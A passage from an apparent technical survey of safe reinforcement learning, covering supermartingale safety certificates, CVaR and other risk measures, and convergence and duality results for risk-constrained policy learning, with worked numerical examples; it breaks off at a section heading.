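Suppose a robot is $k$ steps from a cliff. It moves one step closer with probability 1/4 and one step away with probability 3/4. The function $3^{-k}$ stays constant on average, because $\tfrac14\cdot 3 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = 1$. If the robot starts five steps away, multiplying the function by $3^5 = 243$ makes it 1 at the start and 243 at the cliff, so the robot falls with probability at most 1/243, or about 0.4%. This bound holds for any number of steps, and the same formula covers infinitely many positions.

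The worst-case risk $\beta$ in the robust shield has the same structure, since it is 1 in bad states and does not rise on average if the agent takes the safest action.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy and a certificate $V$ together as neural networks. The system must also reach a target, so $V$ is required to fall by at least some $\epsilon > 0$ in expectation at each step until it does. Since $V$ cannot fall below zero, this decrease cannot continue forever. If $V$ starts at 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, the system reaches either the target or a state where $V$ is at least 100 within about 33 steps on average.

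This method handles continuous states but not unknown dynamics, because it requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances. The strict decrease leaves some room for error in the model. If $V$ changes by at most 100 per unit of distance, a next state that differs from the prediction by 0.0003 changes $V$ by at most 0.03. A certificate with $\epsilon = 0.03$ therefore still limits the probability of failure in any real system whose next state is always within 0.0003 of the model's prediction.

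### Checking a certificate everywhere

A neural network that satisfies the conditions at a million sampled states may still violate them between the samples. Žikelić and colleagues therefore place a grid over the state space and check a stricter condition at each grid point. Let $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_V$ limit how fast the dynamics, the policy and $V$ can change with their inputs. If every state is within distance $\tau$ of a grid point, it is enough that

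$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1})] < V(x_t) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big),$$

at the grid points. Between a grid point and a nearby state, $V$ itself changes by at most $L_V\tau$ and its expected next value by at most $L_V L_f(L_\pi+1)\tau$, so the margin $\tau K$ covers both. For the limits on starting and unsafe states, the algorithm calculates bounds on $V$ over each whole grid cell. If a check fails, the algorithm adds the offending points to the training data, retrains the networks and tries again on a finer grid.

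The number of grid points rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Suppose the starting and unsafe states are one unit apart. A 1% failure limit requires $V$ to rise from 1 to 100 over that distance, so $L_V$ is at least 99. With $L_V = 100$ and $L_f = L_\pi = 1$, $K$ is 300, and a decrease of 0.03 per step requires $\tau$ to be below 0.0001. If the state space is two units wide in each direction, the grid needs about 400 million points in two dimensions and more than $10^{21}$ in five. A failure limit of 0.1% would make $V$ ten times as steep, and the five-dimensional grid would need 100,000 times as many points for the same decrease per step.

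On three simulated tasks, Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding two obstacles. The method failed on all three tasks when they tried to certify briefly trained policies without changing them. Training the policy together with the certificate succeeded on two of the three.

Later work builds the check into training. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extended neural certificates to continuous-time systems. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divide the space into cells and calculate the worst possible violation in each. The training loss is a weighted sum of these violations, so the certificate is valid everywhere once the loss reaches zero. Their algorithm splits the cells with the largest violations and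 merges others to limit the total number. The method worked in up to five dimensions.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. Their method scales to at least 10 dimensions, but it guarantees only, with high confidence, that the conditions hold outside a small part of the space. In 10 dimensions, a cube half as wide as the space has only 0.1% of its volume. If the conditions fail in such a region and the system spends much of its time there, $V$ can keep rising and the 1% bound no longer follows. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an acute need for methods that scale.

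### Using a value function as the certificate

Reinforcement learning already produces a function over states, the value function. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that with a suitable reward it can serve as a certificate. In the simplest case, the agent receives a reward of 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere. Outside the target, the value function satisfies $V^\pi(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$, so the expected next value is $V^\pi(s)/\gamma$, which is larger than $V^\pi(s)$. The function

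$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi(s)$$

is therefore non-negative and falls in expectation until the agent reaches the target.

Abate and colleagues extend this to all LTL rules, in finite and continuous state spaces. Their certificates show that a policy satisfies a rule with probability 1, so they do not cover policies that are allowed a small risk of violating it. One version of the reward requires knowing which sets of states the policy can never leave, while another requires only the rule.

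The theorem applies to the exact value function, but reinforcement learning usually produces an approximation. If the agent needs up to $\bar H$ steps on average to reach the rewarded states, $W$ is guaranteed to fall by at least $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\bar H-1}$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar H = 100$, this is 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 100, so errors of 0.002 in the learned values could turn a decrease into an increase. Abate and colleagues tested the method on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly. In a continuous space, someone would still have to check the learned function over every state.

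## Constraints on risk measures and how tail risk is computed

Shields and certificates limit how often a run fails, but not how bad the failures are. A limit on the failure probability doesn't distinguish a scratch from a serious crash if both count as failures. A risk measure turns the distribution of a cost into one number that can give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and a constraint can limit that number.

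### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode and $\alpha$ a level such as 0.95. The value-at-risk is the smallest threshold that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{x : \Pr(C\le x)\ge\alpha\}.$$

The constraint $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ is therefore equivalent to the chance constraint $\Pr(C\le d)\ge\alpha$. Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. At level 0.95, A has a VaR of 1 and B has a VaR of 0. B is therefore safer by this measure, and would still be if its cost in the rare episodes were a million.

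Conditional value-at-risk averages VaR over all the levels above $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du.$$

For A, the CVaR is 1. For B, the worst 5% of episodes consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so the CVaR is $(0.01\times100)/0.05 = 20$. CVaR is never below VaR at the same level, so any policy that meets a limit on CVaR also meets the corresponding chance constraint.

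CVaR is often defined as the average cost of the episodes that cost at least the VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but can be badly wrong for others. B has a VaR of 0, and every episode costs at least that much, so this definition gives the overall mean of 1 instead of 20.

Most algorithms use a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_s\Big\{s+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-s)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

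Here $(C-s)_+$ is the overrun, the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $s$. Raising $s$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by $\Pr(C>s)/(1-\alpha)$. For a continuous distribution, the two changes cancel when $\Pr(C>s)=1-\alpha$, so the minimizing threshold is the VaR. For B, the expression equals $20+0.8s$ between $s=0$ and $s=100$, and its minimum is 20 at $s=0$.

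A second formula, the dual, describes CVaR as the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by changing the outcome probabilities. The adversary may multiply each probability by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. At level 0.95 the largest multiplier is 20, so the adversary can raise the chance of B's bad episodes from 1% to 20%, which gives an expected cost of 20.

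Some of the papers below use rewards instead of costs and define $\alpha$ as the fraction of outcomes in the worst tail, so their $\alpha = 0.05$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.95$ here.

### Coherence and wider families of risk measures

A risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if it has four properties, which *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lists as monotonicity, convexity, positive homogeneity and translation invariance:

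- If one cost is never higher than another, its risk is not higher either.
- Averaging two costs never gives a higher risk than the average of their risks.
- Doubling a cost doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.

The second and third properties imply that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not. Suppose two robots each cause damage of 100 with probability 0.04, independently. Each robot's VaR at level 0.95 is 0. The chance that at least one causes damage is 7.84%, so the VaR of their combined damage is 100. An operator who checked each robot separately against a VaR limit below 100 would approve a pair that exceeds it. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile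 Risk Criteria* (2015) also criticizes VaR for ignoring the size of costs beyond the threshold.

Spectral risk measures generalize CVaR by weighting the levels differently:

$$\rho_\phi(C)=\int_0^1\phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du,$$

where the weights $\phi$ are non-negative, never decrease as $u$ rises, and integrate to one. These conditions make every spectral measure coherent. A user who cares about both the average and the tail could put half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at level 0.95, which gives 1 for A and 10.5 for B.

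Lee and colleagues use another family, the optimized certainty equivalents. For costs, these have the form

$$\rho(C)=\inf_t\big\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(C-t)]\big\}.$$

One can think of $t$ as an amount paid in advance and $g$ as the price of any difference between that amount and the actual cost. Choosing $g(x)=x_+/(1-\alpha)$ gives CVaR, and choosing $g(x)=(e^{\beta x}-1)/\beta$ gives the entropic risk measure, $\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$. With $\beta=0.1$, the entropic risk measure is 1 for A and about 54 for B. If all of B's costs doubled, it would more than double, to about 154, so it is not coherent. It belongs to the wider class of convex risk measures, which *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) describes as a weaker notion.

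### Three places to apply a risk measure

A static risk measure applies once, to the total cost of an episode. A nested risk measure applies at every step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of everything after it:

$$\rho\big(c_0+\gamma\,\rho(c_1+\gamma\,\rho(c_2+\cdots))\big),$$

where each $\rho$ uses the information available at that step. A reward-based risk measure, the kind Lee and colleagues use, pools the costs of single steps over time and measures the risk of this pooled distribution.

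The table compares them at level 0.95 without discounting. The third policy is the earlier one with an independent 1% chance of a cost at each step.

| Policy | Expected total | VaR of total | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Pooled CVaR per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Independent costs | 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 20 | 0.2 |

The last column is the same for every policy because the pooled distribution depends only on the occupancy measure. A single step has cost 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR is $0.01/0.05=0.2$. The pooled version therefore does not distinguish A from B, and neither does a limit on expected cost.

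A static limit is the easiest to explain to a user: the worst 5% of episodes cost at most $d$ on average.

A nested limit cannot be interpreted as a share of episodes in this way. Its advantage is that it can be calculated step by step, using equations derived in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). But it can be very conservative. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, using the adversary. With a nested measure, the adversary can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by 20 at every step, whereas with a static measure, the product of the multipliers along an episode can be at most 20. For the policy with independent costs, the nested adversary raises the probability of a cost from 1% to 20% at all 100 steps, so the nested measure gives 20, while the static measure gives 3.4.

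A policy that meets a limit on nested CVaR can still exceed the same limit on static CVaR. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a certain cost of 9 or to a gamble that costs 10 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. At level 0.5, the nested CVaR is 9, but the static CVaR, the average cost of the worst half of episodes, is 9.25. The nested adversary can at most double a probability at each step. The static adversary only has to keep the product of its changes over the episode at or below 2, so it can halve the chance of reaching the gamble and then quadruple the chance of losing it.

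A reward-based limit caps the average cost of the worst 5% of steps, pooled over all episodes. This also bounds the cost of whole episodes. If the total cost of a $T$-step episode exceeds $Ts$, the excess is at most the sum of the amounts by which single steps exceed $s$. Substituting this into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that the static CVaR is at most $T$ times the pooled CVaR. The bound is exact for B, since $100\times0.2=20$, but 20 times too high for A, so a user who relied on it to limit the static CVaR to 10 would have to reject A as well as B. The same argument works with discounting if $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$.

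### Why the best action depends on the cost so far

Dynamic programming solves a decision problem backwards, finding the best action for the last step, then for the step before, and so on. This works for expected costs because the expected total is the expected cost of the first step plus the expected cost of the rest, so costs already incurred don't affect the best choice. Static CVaR does not split up in this way.

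Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability at the first step, whatever it does. At the second step, it can choose a safe action with a cost of 5 or a gamble with a cost of 20 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The objective is to minimize CVaR at level 0.5, which is the average total cost over the worst half of episodes.

| After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 10 | Static CVaR |
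|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 15 |
| Safe | Gamble | 14 |
| Gamble | Safe | 16 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 16 |

The best policy gambles only after a bad start. If the agent plays safe after a good start, the episodes that begin with a cost of 10 make up the whole worst half, so only their average cost matters. The gamble is better there because it adds 4 on average, compared with 5 for playing safe. The policy doesn't gamble after a good start because a loss of 20 would put an otherwise low-cost episode among the worst.

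A policy that ignores the first cost can do no better than 15, even if it randomizes. A planner that used only the CVaR of the remaining cost would calculate 5 for the safe action and 8 for the gamble, so it would always choose the safe action.

Static CVaR can also fail to penalize avoidable costs. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) gives an example in which two policies have the same CVaR, although one incurs an avoidable cost of 0.5 after a lucky first step. Even with this extra cost, those episodes have lower total costs than the worst half, so the CVaR is unaffected.

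### Adding the threshold to the state

The remedy is to let the policy depend on the cost accumulated so far. Bäuerle and Ott start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and change the order of two minimizations, which is always valid:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_s\Big\{s+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\min_\pi\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-s)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $s$, the inner problem minimizes an ordinary expectation. It becomes an MDP once the state includes $s_t$, the part of the threshold that remains. This remainder starts at $s$ and follows the same update as the earlier remaining budget, $s_{t+1}=(s_t-c_t)/\gamma$. Unlike with the budget, the agent may exceed the threshold, but it is penalized for the excess. The algorithm solves the inner problem for every $s$ by dynamic programming and then chooses the best starting threshold.

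In the example above, with $s=10$ and no discounting, a first cost of 10 uses up the whole threshold. All further cost is then overrun, so the gamble is best, with an expected overrun of 4. If the first cost is 0, the whole threshold remains and the safe action causes no overrun. The average overrun is 2, and the formula gives $10+2/0.5=14$, the value of the best policy.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that, for episodes of fixed length, an optimal policy needs no other information about the past. They assume bounded, non-negative costs and some continuity conditions that always hold with finitely many states and actions. They also extend the method to infinite horizons. An agent that keeps the threshold fixed, rather than the level $\alpha$, never gains by changing its plan partway through, because the rest of an optimal policy remains optimal for the updated threshold.

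The difficulty is computation, because the threshold is a continuous variable with a potentially wide range.

### A shortcut that failed

Chow and colleagues proposed to track a risk level between 0 and 1 instead. Write $\rho_y$ for the average over the worst share $y$ of outcomes, so that $\rho_{0.05}$ is CVaR at level 0.95. For a policy whose actions do not depend on $y$, the dual formula gives a correct recursion:

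$$\rho_y(C\mid x)=c+\gamma\max_{\xi}\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x)\,\xi(x')\,\rho_{y\,\xi(x')}(C'\mid x'),$$

where $C'$ is the cost from the next step on, $\xi$ lies between 0 and $1/y$, and its average is one. Suppose half of all episodes go left, and the worst 5% of episodes all do so. They are then the worst 10% of the episodes on the left, so $\xi$ is 2 on the left and 0 on the right.

To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues inserted a minimum over actions at every step. They claimed that this gave the optimal policy for all risk levels at once, and several later papers adopted the method.

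*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted the claim with an example that has only one decision. The example uses rewards, so CVaR averages the lowest ones. An agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability. On the right it receives 10. On the left it can choose a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. Over the worst half of episodes, the certain option averages 0 and the gamble averages −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the recursion returns 4.

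The error comes from the order of the choices. Let $\zeta$ be the share of the worst half that the adversary takes from the left. In reality, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds, with $\zeta=1$ against the certain option and $\zeta=0.4$ against the gamble. In the recursion, the adversary chooses $\zeta$ first and the agent responds, so the adversary's best choice is $\zeta=0.6$. The worst 60% of outcomes on the left average 0 for either action, and the right contributes $0.4\times10=4$. Because the two actions tie, the method may return the gamble, whose true value is −14.

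A finer grid of risk levels cannot correct this error, which is dangerous because it makes the policy look safer than it is. If a user required a value of at least 2, the recursion would report that the requirement was met, although no policy can meet it. Hau and colleagues show that a similar recursion works for VaR, where both choices are maximizations and their order makes no difference. Their counterexample does not apply to methods that track the accumulated cost.

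Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the way a policy's actions depend on the risk level. The recursion gives a policy's true CVaR only if someone could assign a risk level to every partial history that satisfies three conditions:

1. The levels at the ends of episodes match the episodes that really are the worst.
2. At each step, the next levels average to the current one.
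3. At the assigned levels, the policy takes the actions that produced those histories.

In a version of the counterexample with a third action, the recursion assigns the left side a risk level of 0.5, at which its policy takes action 2. Under that action, the episodes on the left are exactly the worst half, so the level there should be 1. But at level 1 the policy would take action 1. No assignment satisfies all the conditions, and the reported value is too high.

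Godbout and Durand also show that no single policy is optimal for every starting risk level. In this example, the best policies for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of outcomes take three different actions on the left, even though all three arrive there with a risk level of 0.5. They therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting level. This result applies to policies that track the risk level. If the state includes a threshold instead, different starting levels correspond to different starting thresholds, so one table of values can serve them all.

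### An update that converges from any bounded starting guess

The threshold method's Bellman operator, the update that calculates each state's value from the values of the next states, converges to the right answer only within a restricted class of unbounded functions. Its only bounded fixed point is zero, which would mean that no policy ever exceeds any threshold. The method also assigns no cost until the end of the episode, which slows learning.

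Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve both problems by subtracting the overrun that has already occurred. In terms of costs, their operator is

$$(\bar T v)(x,s)=\min_a\Big\{(c-s)_+-(-s)_+ +\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v\big(x',\tfrac{s-c}{\gamma}\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

Together, the first two terms are the overrun that this step adds. With non-negative costs, this overrun is zero until the threshold is used up and equals the full cost afterwards. The agent therefore gets feedback as soon as an overrun begins, but still none before then. Each application shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, so the method converges to the correct values from any bounded starting guess.

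A computer still has to round the threshold to a grid. Rounding it down gives a pessimistic estimate of the best CVaR, and rounding it up gives an optimistic one. If the grid spacing is $\Delta$, each estimate is within

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}$$

of the optimum. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step and level 0.95, this is $1{,}980\,\Delta$. A grid of 5,000 thresholds between −100 and 100 then allows an error of 79 on a scale of 100, and an error of 1 would require about 396,000 thresholds per state.

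The two estimates are more useful than this worst-case formula because a user can calculate both and see how far apart they are. The returned policy's true CVaR is at least as good as the pessimistic estimate, so the policy is feasible if that estimate is within the limit. If even the optimistic estimate exceeds the limit, no policy is feasible. These conclusions require a known model and fully converged values. A version that learns from experience converges to the grid solution if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, but it has no error bound for finite data.

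Muni and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid where a robot with noisy movements had to reach a goal. The penalty was 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. They used 5,000 thresholds and ran 10,000 episodes for each trained policy. When they counted only the worst small share of outcomes, both versions achieved a better CVaR than a policy trained on the average, and the robot took a longer route with fewer craters. The learned version differed slightly from the calculated one near the point where the preferred route changed. As the grid became finer, the optimistic and pessimistic estimates converged. All the experiments used tables of values, so they do not show how well the method works with neural networks.

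### Risk in systems that run indefinitely

In systems without episodes, CVaR naturally applies to the long-run distribution of single-step rewards, as *Burning RED* (2024) explains. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) study the same criterion for costs in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*. It pools costs across periods without discounting, and they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish isolated costly periods from clusters. It suits an operator who cares about how often single periods are costly and how costly they are, but not one who could be ruined by a long run of costly periods.

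The algorithm learns from one continuous run, without a model, by updating three things after every step. The first is an estimate $v$ of the VaR. At level $\alpha=0.95$, the estimate rises by 0.95 times a small step size when the cost exceeds $v$ and falls by 0.05 times the step size otherwise, so it settles where 5% of costs exceed it. The second is a table of action values for the modified cost $v+(c-v)_+/(1-\alpha)$. The third is the policy, which moves slowly towards the actions with the lowest values.

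Wang and colleagues prove that the first two estimates track the changing policy, even if the agent tries some actions ever more rarely. They also prove that the policy converges to a locally optimal policy if it comes close enough to that policy late enough in training, and if the best action in each state is strictly better than the others. The theorem also assumes continuous cost distributions, which excludes costs that are always 0 or 1. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the algorithm came closer to the best CVaR on average than RED, an earlier method for this criterion, and its preferred actions changed less often.

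All these algorithms optimize CVaR, or a combination of CVaR and the mean, rather than constraining CVaR. Minimizing the CVaR of a cost can show whether a limit is achievable, but the resulting policy may earn little reward. To find the best policy within the limit, an algorithm has to account for both the return and the tail of the cost.

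## What can be proved when learning under a risk constraint

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, first posted in 2015 by Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, presents a primal-dual algorithm with one extra variable for learning under a CVaR limit and proves that it converges to a locally optimal policy. Stronger guarantees are harder to prove for CVaR than for expected costs, because CVaR is not linear in the occupancy measure.

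### Turning the limit into an expectation

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and write the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression as

$$H(\pi,s)=s+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-s)_+\big].$$

Because CVaR is the lowest value of $H$ over all thresholds, the limit $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ holds if and only if $H(\pi,s)\le d$ for some threshold $s$.

A badly chosen threshold $s$ can only make a policy look riskier than it is. Policy B, which costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, has $H=20+0.8s$ at level 0.95. With a limit of 25, a threshold of 5 gives 24 and shows that B is feasible, while a threshold of 10 gives 28 and does not show whether B is feasible.

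The algorithm can therefore search for a policy and a threshold together. With a price $\lambda$ on the excess, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,s,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(H(\pi,s)-d\big).$$

### Three updates at three speeds

In each round, the algorithm runs $N$ episodes with the current policy parameters $\theta$ and records the return $R_i$ and cost $C_i$ of each. It then makes three updates, given here for rewards instead of the costs in the original:

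$$s \leftarrow s-\eta_s\,\lambda\Big(1-\frac{\text{share of episodes with } C_i\ge s}{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta_\theta\,\frac1N\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(\text{episode } i)\Big(R_i-\frac{\lambda\,(C_i-s)_+}{1-\alpha}\Big),$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \Big[\lambda+\eta_\lambda\Big(s+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac1N\sum_i (C_i-s)_+-d\Big)\Big]_+ .$$

At level 0.95, the threshold $s$ rises when more than 5% of episodes have a cost of at least $s$ and falls when fewer do, so it tracks the VaR. The policy update makes actions in high-return episodes more likely and penalizes actions in episodes whose cost exceeded $s$. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the estimated $H$ is above the limit.

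Each of the three step sizes must shrink slowly enough that its sum is infinite and fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The ratios $\eta_\theta/\eta_s$ and $\eta_\lambda/\eta_\theta$ must also go to zero, so that the threshold updates fastest and the Lagrange multiplier slowest. The threshold then behaves as if the policy and the multiplier were constant, and the policy behaves as if the threshold had already settled and the multiplier were constant. The proof can therefore treat the three updates one at a time.

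The proof also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, that the action probabilities vary smoothly with $\theta$, and that some policy is strictly within the limit. It first shows that the noisy updates follow the path of a smooth differential equation. It then uses the Lagrangian to show that this path settles at a point where no small change of policy or threshold raises $\mathcal{L}$ and no change of the Lagrange multiplier lowers it. Such a point is a local saddle point, and its policy is locally optimal for the constrained problem.

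Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also give versions that learn at every step rather than after whole episodes. These versions add the remaining threshold to the state and learn a value function, which must be updated at a fourth speed, faster than the other three. A similar algorithm handles chance constraints.

### What local convergence leaves out

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the separation of speeds suggests that convergence could be slow. For example, step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ at update $k$ satisfy all the conditions. With these, the threshold's step size is 2.5 times the policy's after 100 updates and becomes 100 times as large only after 10 billion.

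A local optimum may be much worse than the best policy, and the algorithm may not reach a feasible policy at all. The two-switch machine from earlier has a cost of 0.6 if the agent flips neither switch, 1 if it flips one and 0 if it flips both. Suppose the limit on CVaR at level 0.5 is 0.5. An agent that flips each switch with probability 0.1 has a CVaR of 0.744. Lowering the probability to zero reduces the CVaR to 0.6, and any small change from there raises it. Because 0.6 is still above the limit, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. Whenever the multiplier reaches its cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues, so it never returns a policy. The assumptions allow this case because they require only that a feasible policy exists, not that small steps can reach it.

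The version that learns from whole episodes also uses policies that depend only on the current state. In the earlier two-step gamble, a policy can meet a CVaR limit of 14.5 only if it depends on the first cost, so the state has to include the accumulated cost.

Even then, the best policy may have to randomize. When minimizing CVaR, some deterministic policy with this memory is always optimal, but under a constraint that is not always true. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that it always is. In the earlier one-decision problem, action 1 has reward 1 and cost 1, and action 0 has neither. If CVaR at level 0.95 may not exceed 0.5, the only feasible deterministic policy is to take action 0, which earns nothing. Taking action 1 in 2.5% of episodes is also feasible and earns 0.025 on average.

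Nor does the theorem limit costs during training, any more than the primal-dual theorems for expected costs do.

### Why a zero duality gap does not carry over

The proof of zero duality gap for expected costs relies on mixing two policies, which averages their costs. This fails for CVaR. Suppose policy X costs exactly 20 in every episode, so its CVaR is 20, the same as B's. If a coin toss decides between them, 0.5% of episodes cost 100 and 50% cost 20. The worst 5% then average

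$$\frac{0.005\times100+0.045\times20}{0.05}=28.$$

So a mixture of two policies can exceed a CVaR limit of 20 even when each policy meets it. This is consistent with the convexity of CVaR as a coherent measure, because that convexity applies to averaging two costs outcome by outcome, not to choosing between them at random.

The threshold does not restore convexity. In the one-decision problem, an agent that takes action 1 with probability $p$ has $H=s+20p(1-s)$ for a threshold $s$ between 0 and 1. $H$ is 0 at $p=s=0$ and 1 at $p=s=1$, but 5.5 halfway between them, where a jointly convex function could be at most 0.5. $H$ is linear in $p$ for a fixed threshold and convex in $s$ for a fixed policy, but the product $ps$ breaks joint convexity.

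The duality gap is large. The best feasible return is 0.025, but for any multiplier $\lambda$, a solver that chooses both $p$ and $s$ can either always take action 1 and set $s=1$, for a value of $1-0.5\lambda$, or never take it and set $s=0$, for a value of $0.5\lambda$. The larger of these values is always at least 0.5. The table compares this approach with other ways of limiting the same cost.

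| Constraint in the one-decision problem | Best return | Lowest dual value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| VaR at most 0.5, written as $\Pr(C>0.5)\le0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CVaR at most 0.5, threshold free | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at most 0.5, threshold fixed at 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

This gap does not arise for VaR because the limit itself serves as the threshold. The probability of exceeding a fixed limit is linear in the occupancy measure of the augmented process, so the theory for expected costs applies to episodes of fixed length. In this respect, a VaR limit is easier to handle than a CVaR limit, even though VaR is not a coherent risk measure.

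Averaging the policies does not help with CVaR either. As before, an agent that solves each penalized problem exactly alternates between always taking action 1 and never taking it. The average policy, $p=0.5$, was optimal under an expected-cost limit, but its CVaR is 1, twice the limit.

The local convergence theorem still holds because it is weaker. At $p=0.025$, $s=0$ and $\lambda=0.05$, no small change raises the Lagrangian, although a jump to $p=s=1$ would raise it from 0.025 to 0.975.

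### Recovering duality one threshold at a time

Lee and colleagues avoid the gap by changing the order of optimization, choosing the threshold first, then the Lagrange multiplier, and then the policy. Their results cover optimized certainty equivalents in general, applied to the pooled costs of individual steps.

For a fixed threshold, the modified cost $s+(c-s)_+/(1-\alpha)$ is an ordinary cost per step. The problem is then a standard CMDP, with zero duality gap if some policy is strictly within the limit. Lee and colleagues assume that this holds for every threshold in some interval $\mathcal{I}$ around the best one, and obtain

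$$\max_{s\in\mathcal{I}}\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\mathcal{L}(\pi,s,\lambda)=\max_{s\in\mathcal{I}}\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi\mathcal{L}(\pi,s,\lambda).$$

Nobody knows $\mathcal{I}$ in advance, so in practice they search over all thresholds from a reasonable starting guess. They leave open whether full duality holds without conditions. If full duality means including the threshold in the inner maximization, the one-decision problem shows that it does not, because pooled risk and static risk are the same with only one step per episode, and the gap is 0.475.

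For neural networks that can imitate any policy to within $\epsilon$, they state a loss of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but the order should be $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Their framework includes expected costs as a special case, so the earlier counterexample to the bound of Paternain and colleagues also applies here.

The algorithm calls a standard reinforcement learning solver for the current penalty weight and threshold, runs the resulting policy, and updates both with a gradient step. It provably approaches a stationary point for the threshold. When sampling noise dominates, the number of rounds needed for a tolerance of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^8$. At $\epsilon=0.1$ that is 100 million rounds, ignoring constants, and each requires a nearly optimal policy. Solver errors also limit accuracy. If they bias the gradient by up to $\delta$, the distance from stationarity can remain as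 high as a constant times $\sqrt{\delta}$, so reducing the bias a hundredfold lowers this limit only tenfold.

The theorem requires the best value to vary smoothly with the multiplier $\lambda$ and the threshold. In the one-decision problem, this value has a kink at $\lambda=0.05$, where the best policy jumps from "always" to "never". Lee and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to smooth such kinks. The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round, and the theorem doesn't bound how far that policy can exceed the limit.

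The experiments used a simple simulated robot on four navigation tasks, with results averaged over the last 10 evaluation episodes. Costs were zero on all four tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for an unconstrained agent, though ten episodes without a cost are still consistent with costs in up to 26% of episodes. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on the button-pressing task but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on the box-pushing task. On harder tasks with a speed limit, the threshold settled at the intended quantile of the robot's speed, as the theory predicts, but this took up to 18 million training steps and careful tuning of the step sizes. The main comparison was with an unconstrained agent, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from using CVaR instead of an expected cost.

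### The same argument for the total cost

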